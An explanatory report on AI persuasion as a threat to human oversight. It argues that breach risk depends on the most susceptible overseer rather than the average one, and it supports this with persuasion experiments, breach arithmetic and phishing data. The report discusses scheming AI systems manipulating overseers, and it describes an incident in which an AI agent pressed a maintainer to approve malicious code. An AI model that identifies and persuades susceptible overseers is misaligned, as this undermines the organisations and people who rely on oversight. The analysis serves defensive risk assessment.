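# How the most susceptible overseer changes estimates of AI persuasion risk

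## Why one persuaded overseer can be enough

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on people to decide what their AI systems may do. For example, an engineer gives a software agent access to a database, a security team sets its permissions, and executives decide whether to sell a new model. An *overseer* is any person whose decision can expand or limit what an AI system can do. In experiments, AI systems have changed people's opinions and persuaded them to sign petitions and give money, so a system might also persuade an overseer to break the rules. A *breach* occurs when an overseer does something that the AI asked for and the rules forbid.

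Experiments on AI persuasion mostly report how far a system moves people on average. In an organisation with a hundred overseers, persuading any one of them could be enough, so the risk may depend on the most susceptible overseer rather than the average one.

### Who the overseers are

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) sorts the relevant decisions into four groups. Development covers testing, training, code review and the choice of research. Containment covers which tools, permissions and resources a system gets. The third group covers monitoring, auditing and incident response, and governance covers policy and standards. An overseer may work in any of the four, and many overseers would not describe their job as overseeing AI.

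The number of people who share these decisions varies a good deal. One engineer may decide what a single software agent is permitted to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by more than one party among the controls on access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Releasing a model involves still more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Such decisions can block a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported in September that, for safety reasons, OpenAI would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

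Some overseers work outside the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for external reviewers of the company's risk reports. Many more will work for ordinary firms and public bodies that use AI. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for another.

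Several groups of researchers have warned that AI systems could persuade their overseers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that their AI systems beat debating champions and professional fundraisers, and warn that systems with goals of their own could sway the judgement of the people who audit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists manipulative content as something that could help an AI system evade oversight.

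Persuasion of an AI's overseers still doesn't fit neatly into existing risk categories. The harmful manipulation category in OpenAI's governance framework is mainly about the public, with election interference and influence operations as its examples, and the company describes its approach to it as exploratory. The company's loss-of-control category covers a model that evades its developer's controls, but its examples are technical, such as hidden flaws in software. Levy and colleagues argue that research has the same gap, because work on controlling untrustworthy AI tends to treat the human reviewer as scarce but reliable, while social scientists who study persuasion mostly measure attitudes on public questions.

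### Opinion, action and manipulation

A breach is an action by an overseer, and changing the overseer's opinion is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause one. A security engineer can become convinced that a system is completely safe and still refuse it access because the rules forbid it. Another engineer can grant access at the end of a long day without having changed their mind about anything.

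The best evidence that AI can be good at changing opinions without being as good at changing actions comes from two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for real petitions, then measured what participants thought of the petition and whether they signed it. The conversations affected both, but the versions of the AI that shifted opinion most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These samples are small enough that a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but two other findings strengthen the case. Instructing the AI to fill the conversation with facts about the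 issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who already had.

If that last result also holds for overseers, the easiest to move to action are those already inclined to say yes, and a test that measures whether people change their minds would miss them. It may not hold, because signing a petition is easy and breaks no rule, while an overseer who commits a breach disobeys an employer's instructions and may lose their job.

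The definition of a breach also doesn't specify how the AI influenced the overseer. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants a false belief. The paper classes threats as coercion rather than persuasion.

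El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in a conversation than in theory. For example, a fitness coach might cite good medical evidence for exercise and shame a client about the client's body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. A person who reasons well from incomplete facts may feed a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

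Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on these definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the manipulation itself whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which arises when the person's belief or behaviour changes to their detriment. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they counted how often a model used manipulative tactics and separately measured how far participants changed their beliefs and their choices, some of which involved money. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well the model succeeded.

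An organisation's risk depends on what the overseer does. An overseer who waives a rule after hearing an honest, well-argued case has committed a breach just as surely as one who believed a lie. A definition of persuasion that covers both cases is broader than that of Levy and colleagues, who restrict the term to communication that misleads or manipulates. The broader definition has a practical advantage, because an organisation can usually establish whether someone broke a rule, but it is much harder to establish whether the argument that persuaded them was fair.

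### The arithmetic of many overseers

An *attempt* is one approach to one person with one request. A person's *compliance probability*, written p, is the chance that they do what the AI asks in one attempt. It does not measure how often an AI system would make such attempts. Levy and colleagues similarly distinguish the chance that a person and an AI interact, the chance that the AI then tries to persuade, and the chance that it succeeds, which corresponds to p.

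Suppose an AI makes one attempt on each of n overseers, all with the same p, and no overseer's answer affects another's. Each refuses with probability 1−p. The chance that all of them refuse is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1−p)^n. In every other case there is at least one breach:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 overseers has an independent 1% chance of complying, the chance that everyone refuses is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is 63%. With ten overseers it is just under 10%, and with 69 it passes 50%. A hundred attempts produce one breach on average, but a breach is not certain because sometimes two or three overseers comply and often none do.

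The 1% is only a round number. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to guess how much a scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision in several hypothetical cases, compared with an AI that was not scheming. Their guesses averaged roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, with wide disagreement. If p were 20%, the chance of a breach with ten overseers would be 89%.

The 63% is high entirely because of the number of people. Everyone in the calculation is equally susceptible, so it doesn't prove that the weakest member of staff decides the outcome, as people sometimes think. Two imaginary organisations with 100 overseers each can show how differences between people matter. In the first, every overseer has a compliance probability of 1%. In the second, 98 overseers would always refuse and two would each comply half the time. The average compliance probability is 1% in both.

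| What the AI does | Chance of a breach, everyone at 1% | Chance of a breach, two people at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on one person at random | 1% | 1% |
| One attempt on every person | 63% | 75% |
| One attempt on the most susceptible person | 1% | 50% |

An AI that approaches one person at random has the same chance of success in both organisations, so the average is enough to work out that chance. If it approaches everybody, the difference between the organisations is modest. The difference becomes very large if the AI can identify the two people.

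*Spread* is how much compliance probability differs from person to person, which is a great deal in the second organisation and not at all in the first. The *tail* is the small share of people with the highest compliance probability, here the two most susceptible people in the second organisation. The *mean effect*, which experiments usually report, is the average change in belief or behaviour across everyone in the experiment compared with a control group. It differs from the average of p. If 3% of people would grant a request after a neutral conversation and 5% after a persuasive one, the mean effect is two percentage points, while the average compliance probability under persuasion is 5%. Neither number describes the tail, so the two imaginary organisations would look alike in an experiment that reported only averages.

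### What the claim assumes

This report tests the claim that the most susceptible overseer matters more than the average one. The claim assumes that persuading any one overseer is enough, that the persuader can reach the most susceptible one, and that nobody raises the alarm. Later sections test each assumption.

One persuaded overseer could plausibly be enough to grant a routine permission, but is much less likely to be enough to release a model, because a persuaded employee would still face an advisory group, the leadership and a board committee. Levy and colleagues account for this with a separate factor for whether a decision takes effect, since colleagues may overrule the person who made it. Where a rule requires a second person's consent, the most susceptible overseer's approval has no effect unless the second person also agrees.

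The table's last row depends most heavily on the assumption that the AI can reach the susceptible person. It needs a channel to that person and a way to identify them, even if only by guessing. Hackenburg and colleagues present evidence that AI is persuasive, but they caution that logins and identity checks may keep a system from the people it is supposed to persuade. If an AI talks only to the three engineers who work with it, only their susceptibility matters, however gullible someone in another department may be.

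The formula also assumes that overseers' decisions are independent, which is the condition real workplaces are most likely to violate. Colleagues share training, managers and habits, so an argument that works on one may work on the rest, and one that fails may fail everywhere. In the extreme case, where 100 overseers each have a 1% chance of complying but would all comply or all refuse together, the chance of a breach is 1% instead of 63%. The formula must also assume that overseers don't warn each other, because a warning from someone who refuses makes every later attempt less likely to succeed.

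The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an AI agent, without instructions to deceive anyone, pressed the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. According to SC Media, an outsider warned the maintainer that the code was harmful, and the maintainer refused to approve it. The warning may have prevented the approval. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the case is poor evidence of how often such attempts would occur in ordinary use. One refusal also can't establish how likely anyone is to comply. But the agent had found a person whose approval it wanted and had a way to reach them.

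## What average effects in AI persuasion experiments show and hide

Most experiments on AI persuasion test members of the public, who discuss policy, choose products or decide whether to give a small sum to charity. Their behaviour is only a rough guide to how an engineer would respond if agreeing to an AI's request meant breaking an employer's rules. An average result also does not show whether the AI influenced everyone slightly or a few people strongly.

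### How far AI moves people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four persuasion experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and then rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

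In the first two studies, the AI raised agreement by about 13.9 points more than the control conversation. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be chance. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These are immediate effects, and most of the shift had faded when the researchers surveyed people again months later.

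The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. An average increase of 17 pence could mean that about a sixth of participants gave away a whole pound they would otherwise have kept, or that everybody gave 17 pence more. More people gave after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and their gifts were larger. This suggests a mixture of the two patterns, but the average can't show what the mixture was.

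*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports the change in the share of people who support a policy. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models. In the first, a chat with an AI raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with a video unrelated to politics. A short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points.

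A change in the share of supporters is easier to relate to a breach than a shift on a rating scale, because it counts only people who crossed the threshold between not supporting and supporting. But it is a net figure, so a 20-point rise could come from 20% of people moving into support while nobody left, or from 30% moving in and 10% moving out. The AI would have persuaded 50% more people in the second case, but the published result would be the same.

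Experiments have also produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found almost no overall difference. The pooled result was 0.02 on Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and the 2026 experiments have superseded the result.

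Hölbling and colleagues also estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the comparisons, and the rest is due to chance. This figure describes variation between averages, so it does not show that some people are much more susceptible than others. Seven studies could have very different averages even if everyone within each study had responded in exactly the same way.

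### Counting the people who act

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to measuring something like a breach, because they counted how many people took a specific action. In conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of steering participants towards one option. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and another did not. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one option, so the published effects measure what the AI added beyond one-sided written information.

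The paper gives its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The raw counts in the appendix can be converted to percentages, which the table shows for the version without manipulative instructions.

| Action | After information cards | After talking to the AI | Odds ratio |
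|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 1.25 |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 1.25 |
| Invested bonus money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 1.38 |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 1.02 |

The petition and the donation have the same odds ratio, although the AI added about five people in every hundred for the petition and between two and three for the donation. Only the petition and investment differences were statistically significant. In all four rows, most of the people who acted after talking to the AI would probably have acted if they had read the cards instead.

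To use these results, an organisation would therefore need to know how often its overseers break the rules without any persuasion. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise a rate of 10% to about 12.2%, and a rate of 0.1% to about 0.125%. The experiments do not show that the ratio would be the same for a forbidden request as for a petition.

Large odds ratios are also easy to misread as the multiple by which the share of people affected grew. In the investment studies, the AI with manipulative instructions had an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening a belief. A belief counted as strengthened if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the option they already favoured. The share of people who did so rose from 16.8% to 49.1%, which is a little less than threefold. The AI also did not always have a larger effect than the cards. In the health studies, the AI without manipulative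 instructions strengthened the preferences of 50% of people, compared with 57.7% for the cards.

The odds ratios also pool the three countries, although results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a further step, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company with staff in Bangalore and London would learn little about either office from the combined figure.

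In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also counted people's choices, in this case while shopping. All five models they tested persuaded people at rates well above the 20% expected by chance, even when the persuasion was subtle.

But even a count of actions doesn't show how compliance probability varies from person to person. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, with three scenarios of each kind. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to a manipulative AI, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. The 42.3% could mean that about two-fifths of the participants gave in every time, or that everyone gave in about two-fifths of the time. The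 AI could rely on many of the participants in the first case but on none in the second.

When each person makes only one yes-or-no decision, publishing a standard deviation would not show whether some people are more susceptible than others. If 5% of people comply, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.22, whether everyone has a 5% chance of complying or one person in twenty is certain to comply and the rest never would.

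### How spread changes the number who cross a threshold

A standard deviation is more informative when people move along a scale. In an invented example, an AI tries to make 500 overseers more willing to grant a forbidden request. Willingness here means readiness to act, since opinions predict actions poorly, and it is measured on a 100-point scale. Each overseer will grant the request only after moving at least 40 points, and the AI moves them by 10 points on average.

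If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is three standard deviations above the average. Only 0.13% of people cross it, which is an expected 0.7 people in a staff of 500 overseers. If the standard deviation is 20 and the average stays the same, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and 6.7% of people cross it, or about 33 of the 500.

A more persuasive AI would make less difference than this. If the average shift doubled to 20 points and the standard deviation stayed at 10, about 11 people would cross the threshold. In this example, an organisation that knew only the average would lack the more important number, the standard deviation.

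That is true only for some thresholds. The next table keeps the average shift at 10 points and varies how far people must move before they act.

| Shift needed before a person acts | People who act, standard deviation 10 | People who act, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 346 | 299 |
| 10 points | 250 | 250 |
| 20 points | 79 | 154 |
| 40 points | 0.7 | 33 |

When a small push is enough to make people act, the average effect predicts fairly well how many will do so, and more variation between people slightly lowers that number because it leaves more of them below the threshold for acting. Variation becomes important when most people would refuse the request. Most would probably refuse to break a security rule, at least in an organisation where people take the rules seriously.

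The bell curve is also an assumption. If a fifth of the staff moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, the average would still be 10 and the standard deviation 20, but 100 people would cross the 40-point threshold instead of 33. If half the staff moved up by 30 points and the other half moved down by 10, the average and standard deviation would again be the same, but nobody would cross the threshold. So the size of the tail would still be very uncertain even if a paper published both figures.

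### Real differences and noise

Part of any spread in the results is noise. Someone who rates a policy at 62 may rate it at 70 fifteen minutes later for reasons unrelated to persuasion. A control group helps researchers estimate this noise, because its members' answers drift too.

For example, suppose that shifts have a standard deviation of 20 among people who talked to the AI and 12 in the control group. If the drift is the same in both groups and unrelated to how susceptible a person is, we can subtract the squares of the standard deviations. This gives 400 − 144 = 256, so the AI's real effects have a standard deviation of √256 = 16. If those effects follow a bell curve with an average of 10, about 15 people out of 500 would be above a threshold of 40. Treating all the observed spread as real would have given about 33.

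The assumption that drift is unrelated to susceptibility may be wrong, and an ordinary trial can't test it. Each participant talks to either the AI or the control, so nobody sees how the same person would have answered at that moment after the other conversation. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) explains that even a randomised experiment therefore cannot identify how individual effects are distributed.

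Researchers can still put limits on the answer. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) proves that the standard deviation of individual effects must lie between the difference of the two groups' standard deviations and their sum. In the example, that range is 8 to 32. If individual effects follow a bell curve, the number of overseers over the threshold could be anything from almost none to 87.

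The upper end of that range requires the people who would have drifted upwards most without the AI to end up lowest with it, which would be odd. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) gives a tighter limit if researchers are willing to rule out such a reversal. The standard deviation in the example could then be no higher than about 23, which would put about 50 people over the threshold. This narrows the range, but it still runs from almost nobody to a tenth of the staff.

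### Why subgroups don't identify susceptible people

Researchers often look for differences between people by dividing them into subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the people the AI was trying to persuade, but they estimated each human persuader's effect separately. This produced 318 estimates, with the 43 coached debaters counted once before coaching and once after. The highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI. For every group of persuaders, they calculated a chance below 0.1% that another person drawn from it would be more persuasive than the AI.

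An organisation would want that sort of calculation for its overseers, but this one concerns the tail of the persuaders. The paper divides the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups based on 14 characteristics, including demographics, politics and psychological traits. The AI had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the subgroups, and its advantage ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

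Those numbers compare the AI with humans, so they don't show how far the AI moved each subgroup. The AI's advantage could be small in a subgroup that resisted both the AI and the humans, or in one that both persuaded easily. The advantage varied most with people's initial views. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agreed had less room to move.

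The main statistical model has a similar limitation. It accounts for differences in how high participants' final ratings tend to be, whoever they talk to, but it includes only a single effect of talking to the AI for everybody. The estimate of the average can be sound even if people respond very differently, but it can't show who moved most.

Treating the two sides differently makes practical sense because estimates for individual participants would be much noisier. The human persuaders averaged about 13 conversations per estimate, while participants in the first three studies averaged about four each, spread across different issues and partners. Even with 13 conversations, if all 318 persuaders were only as good as the AI, a standard test would flag about 16 of them as better by chance. The test actually flagged three. A search for the most susceptible participants would produce many false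 positives of the same kind.

Even a correct subgroup average is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose half of the 500 staff are new and half are experienced, and the AI moves new employees by 12 points on average and experienced ones by 8, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. About 20 new employees and 14 experienced ones would cross the 40-point threshold. If the organisation kept every new employee away from the AI, it would exclude 230 people who would not have crossed the threshold and still leave 14 who would.

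In this example, length of service explains only 1% of the variation in how far people move. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* separates the variation that measured characteristics explain from the variation that remains among people who share those characteristics. Experiments can estimate the first part but can only set limits on the second, which may account for most of the tail of highly susceptible people.

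Personality measures might predict susceptibility better than age or job title, but the evidence so far is weak. Sabour and colleagues found that lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial choices, while the links with unemployment and trust in AI were not statistically significant. A newer experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), gave participants a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Records of the same people over several conversations, such as those in the *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset, could also help distinguish lasting susceptibility from temporary susceptibility.

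Recruitment can remove some of the most susceptible people before an experiment begins. Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded participants who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task, and they caution that people who would never volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. An employer's staff will include some of the people these experiments miss.

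### Spread among simulated subjects

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports statistics that most experiments leave out. For each of ten models tested at Shanghai AI Laboratory, it gives the mean, standard deviation and skew of the opinion shifts the model caused. Skew measures whether the unusual results lie mostly on one side of the average. The mean shifts ranged from 2.69 to 5.21 and the standard deviations from 1.52 to 2.97.

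But each model tried to persuade another language model that was playing a voter, so the standard deviations describe how conversations with a simulated voter varied. They don't measure how employees differ from one another. Liu and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with human participants, but these statistics come from the simulated one.

The simulated voter was also easy to persuade. It moved in the intended direction in 82–99% of conversations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a general tendency of language models to comply. The skew was negative for all ten models, so the unusual conversations were mostly ones where the voter moved less than normal. An organisation worried about its most susceptible overseer needs to know about the opposite tail, where people move more than normal. Simulated subjects might become useful for this purpose if someone showed that they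 varied in the same way as real staff, but a test in which nearly all of them give way is a poor starting point.

### What averages are good for

The average is still worth measuring because it is the one feature of the individual effects that a randomised trial can estimate without assumptions about how those effects vary. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation, including in how susceptible they are, so the difference between their average ratings afterwards is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on individuals. Subtracting the groups' extreme ratings doesn't give a similar estimate of the most extreme individual effects. For example, the person with the highest rating in the AI group may have started with a high rating and barely moved.

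Averages also help explain why an AI is persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of their AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An organisation could reasonably take this as a hint that long, fast messages deserve attention, although nobody in the experiment was asked to break a rule.

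For mass persuasion, the average is usually the right figure. If a campaign talks to a million voters and raises support by two percentage points, it gains 20,000 supporters, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which voters they are. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. The average is less useful for estimating the risk of a breach, because one person's compliance can cause a breach even if 499 others refuse.

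The case for averages is also partly about sample size. If 0.13% of people would cross the threshold, an experiment with 1,000 people in its AI group would contain one or two of them, and researchers couldn't reliably tell them apart from people whose answers had drifted. Researchers mostly don't have data on a tail this small, though critics of averages sometimes write as if they had it and chose not to report it.

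Experiments can be used to study larger tails, such as the most affected tenth of participants. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests for quantiles of individual effects, such as the level that this tenth exceeded. The tests use the random assignment and don't require a bell curve. They could show that an AI had moved at least some people a long way, which a mean effect can't show, but they wouldn't reveal who those people were.

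## How unevenly employees fall for phishing emails

Researchers need several decisions from each person to measure how much compliance probability varies. Many employers already have such data because they send their staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password. They record who falls for each email and send another some weeks later.

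These tests also take place in real working conditions, with the emails arriving among ordinary messages. Clicking goes against the employer's security advice, so a click resembles a breach more closely than signing a petition does. It is a poor match in other respects, because most phishing tests use a single generic message rather than a conversation, and people who click rarely know they are breaking a rule. The data are therefore better evidence of how unevenly people comply than of how often an overseer would comply with an AI.

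### Eight emails to 14,733 employees

The most useful counts come from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which reports a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company chose 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Some asked people to check their password or move their account to a new system, and others announced a parcel. Staff knew that the company ran phishing exercises but not that this study was under way.

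Recipients clicked on 6,680 of the 117,864 emails (5.67%), but 4,729 people (32.1%) clicked at least once over the 15 months. Of these, 1,448 clicked at least twice, and one person fell for six of the eight emails. The company also recorded what it called dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the fake website. In total, 3,747 people took 4,885 of these actions, and 896 of them did so more than once.

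Security researchers call an employee who falls for several simulated phishing emails a *repeat clicker*. Of the 14,733 employees, 1,448 (9.8%) were repeat clickers, and they made 51% of the clicks. Chance would produce much of this pattern even if no one were unusually susceptible. If every employee had exactly the same probability of clicking, some would still click twice by chance, and they would account for about a third of all clicks. To measure how much susceptibility varies, we need to know how many more repeat clickers there were than chance would produce.

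### Fitting a curve to the clicks

Suppose first that everyone had the same 5.67% chance of clicking on each of eight emails. The chance of ignoring all eight would be (1 − 0.0567)^8, or 62.7%, so 37.3% of the staff would click at least once. A single click could come on any of the eight emails, so the chance of clicking exactly once would be 8 × 0.0567 × (1 − 0.0567)^7, or 30.1%. The remaining 7.2% or so of the staff, 1,055 people, would click at least twice.

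Fewer people clicked at least once, and more clicked repeatedly, than we would expect for the same number of clicks if everyone were equally likely to click. This pattern is consistent with some people being more likely to click than others.

A *beta distribution* is one way to describe how much they differ. It is a curve that shows how common each compliance probability is, and two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. The average compliance probability is a/(a + b). For a given average, people are more alike when a + b is larger. If we pick an employee at random, the chance that they ignore all eight emails is

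b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 7)/(a + b + 7)

Each fraction is the chance that someone who has ignored every email so far will ignore the next one. The fractions get larger because someone who has ignored several emails is probably one of the more careful employees.

We chose a and b so that the curve's average is 5.67% and the chance of clicking at least once is 32.1%. This gives an a of about 0.91 and a b of about 15.1. The curve then predicts about 1,440 repeat clickers, and the company recorded 1,448. This comparison tests the curve because we didn't use the number of repeat clickers to choose a and b.

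The same method works for dangerous actions, with a about 0.90 and b about 20.9. The curve predicts that about 900 people would take a dangerous action more than once.

| | Recorded | If everyone were alike | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked at least once | 4,729 | 5,495 | 4,729 (fitted) |
| Clicked at least twice | 1,448 | 1,055 | about 1,440 |
| Took a dangerous action at least once | 3,747 | 4,232 | 3,747 (fitted) |
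| Took a dangerous action at least twice | 896 | 600 | about 900 |

On the curve for clicks, half the staff have a compliance probability below 4%, about 18% are above 10%, and about 3% are above 20%. Most people are below the average, and the number of people falls gradually as the probability rises above it, so the company doesn't split into a careful majority and a few people who click on everything.

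Other distributions would fit nearly as well. If a fifth of the staff each had a 16.8% chance of clicking and everyone else had a 2.9% chance, the result would match the average and the 32.1%, with about 1,420 repeat clickers. But nobody in that company would have a chance of clicking above 17%, while the beta distribution puts about 5% of the staff above that level. Both distributions are consistent with the counts of people who clicked at least once and at least twice, so those counts indicate the spread fairly well but the tail much less well.

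Part of the fitted spread also comes from the experiment's design. Lain and colleagues were testing warnings that appeared above suspicious emails. A third of the staff saw a short warning, a third saw a detailed one and a third saw none. People without a warning clicked on 10.1% of the emails, compared with 3.6% and 3.3% in the other two groups. These differences account for about a third of the fitted curve's variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the warnings had been the only source of variation, about 1,220 people would have clicked at least twice. The actual number was well above that, so people did differ, but by less than the curve suggests. Without the differences between warning groups, the standard deviation of compliance probability would be about 4.6 percentage points instead of 5.6.

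The fit also errs in the other direction because it treats all eight emails as equally tempting. If some were much more tempting than others and everyone were equally susceptible, more than 37.3% of the staff would have clicked at least once. The gap between that higher share and the actual 32.1% would be wider, and so would the estimated spread in susceptibility.

### A second workforce

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides a good check because it covers a different kind of employer and gives more detailed counts. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent 19,789 employees one phishing email a month for eight months. Clicking the link counted as a failure, and 56% of the employees failed at least once.

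The failure rates for the individual emails imply a total of about 18,800 failures. Fitting the beta distribution to that total and the 56%, and assuming everyone received all eight emails, gives an a of about 1.7 and a b of about 12.9.

| Failed at least | Recorded | If everyone were alike | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 56% | 64% | 56% (fitted) |
| Twice | 25.9% | 24% | 25% |
| Three times | 9.8% | 6% | 10% |
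| Four times | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3% |

The number of people who failed at least two tests reveals almost no spread in susceptibility, because it is close to what chance would produce. But nearly four times as many people failed four or more tests as we would expect if everyone were equally susceptible, and one employee failed all eight. The beta distribution comes close to the number who failed four or more, even though it was not fitted to that number.

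The average failure rate was about twice that at the first company, but the correlation between one person's responses to any two emails was almost the same. In a beta distribution this correlation equals 1/(a + b + 1), which is about 0.06 for both workforces. With a correlation that low, an employer can learn very little about a person from a single test. The low correlation is also consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and then failed on the eighth.

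Two employers are too few to show that the same spread exists everywhere, and average rates do differ. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that the rate of dangerous responses varied so much between organisations that results from one could not be reproduced across industries. The security company Fortra recorded a click rate of 5.42% across 14 million recipients, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). That is close to the figure from Lain and colleagues, but the average across the experiments in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* was 21%. An organisation that wanted to use one of these curves would at least need to measure its own average first.

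### Whether the same people keep clicking

The beta distribution assumes that each person has a fixed compliance probability. But there could also be too many repeat clickers if everybody started out the same and clicking once made a person more likely to click again, perhaps because nothing bad happened the first time. The totals would look similar in both cases. The difference matters to an organisation because in the second case each successful attempt would make a person more susceptible.

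Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate the two explanations. They analysed the responses of 19,341 faculty and staff at a large research university to 17 phishing tests between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. The curve fitted to the first company's data gives about the same ratio, with an 11.2% chance of clicking on the next email for someone who has clicked on one and a 5.4% chance for someone who has not.

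Hydari and colleagues estimate that the earlier click itself raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from a model that adjusts for lasting differences between employees, using their first response and several other characteristics. The higher estimate comes from a model that adjusts similarly and also reweights the data, because a person's earlier clicks and reports affect both whether they click this time and what they do next.

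The paper concludes that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. That follows from the lower estimate of the earlier click's effect, which would leave almost 90% of the 10.8-point gap to lasting differences, but not from the higher one, which would attribute about two-thirds of the gap to the earlier click. Hydari and colleagues treat the higher figure as their main estimate, while acknowledging that it may be too high if their adjustment missed some of the lasting differences. Their data therefore support the existence of lasting differences more firmly than the claim that these differences explain most repeat clicking.

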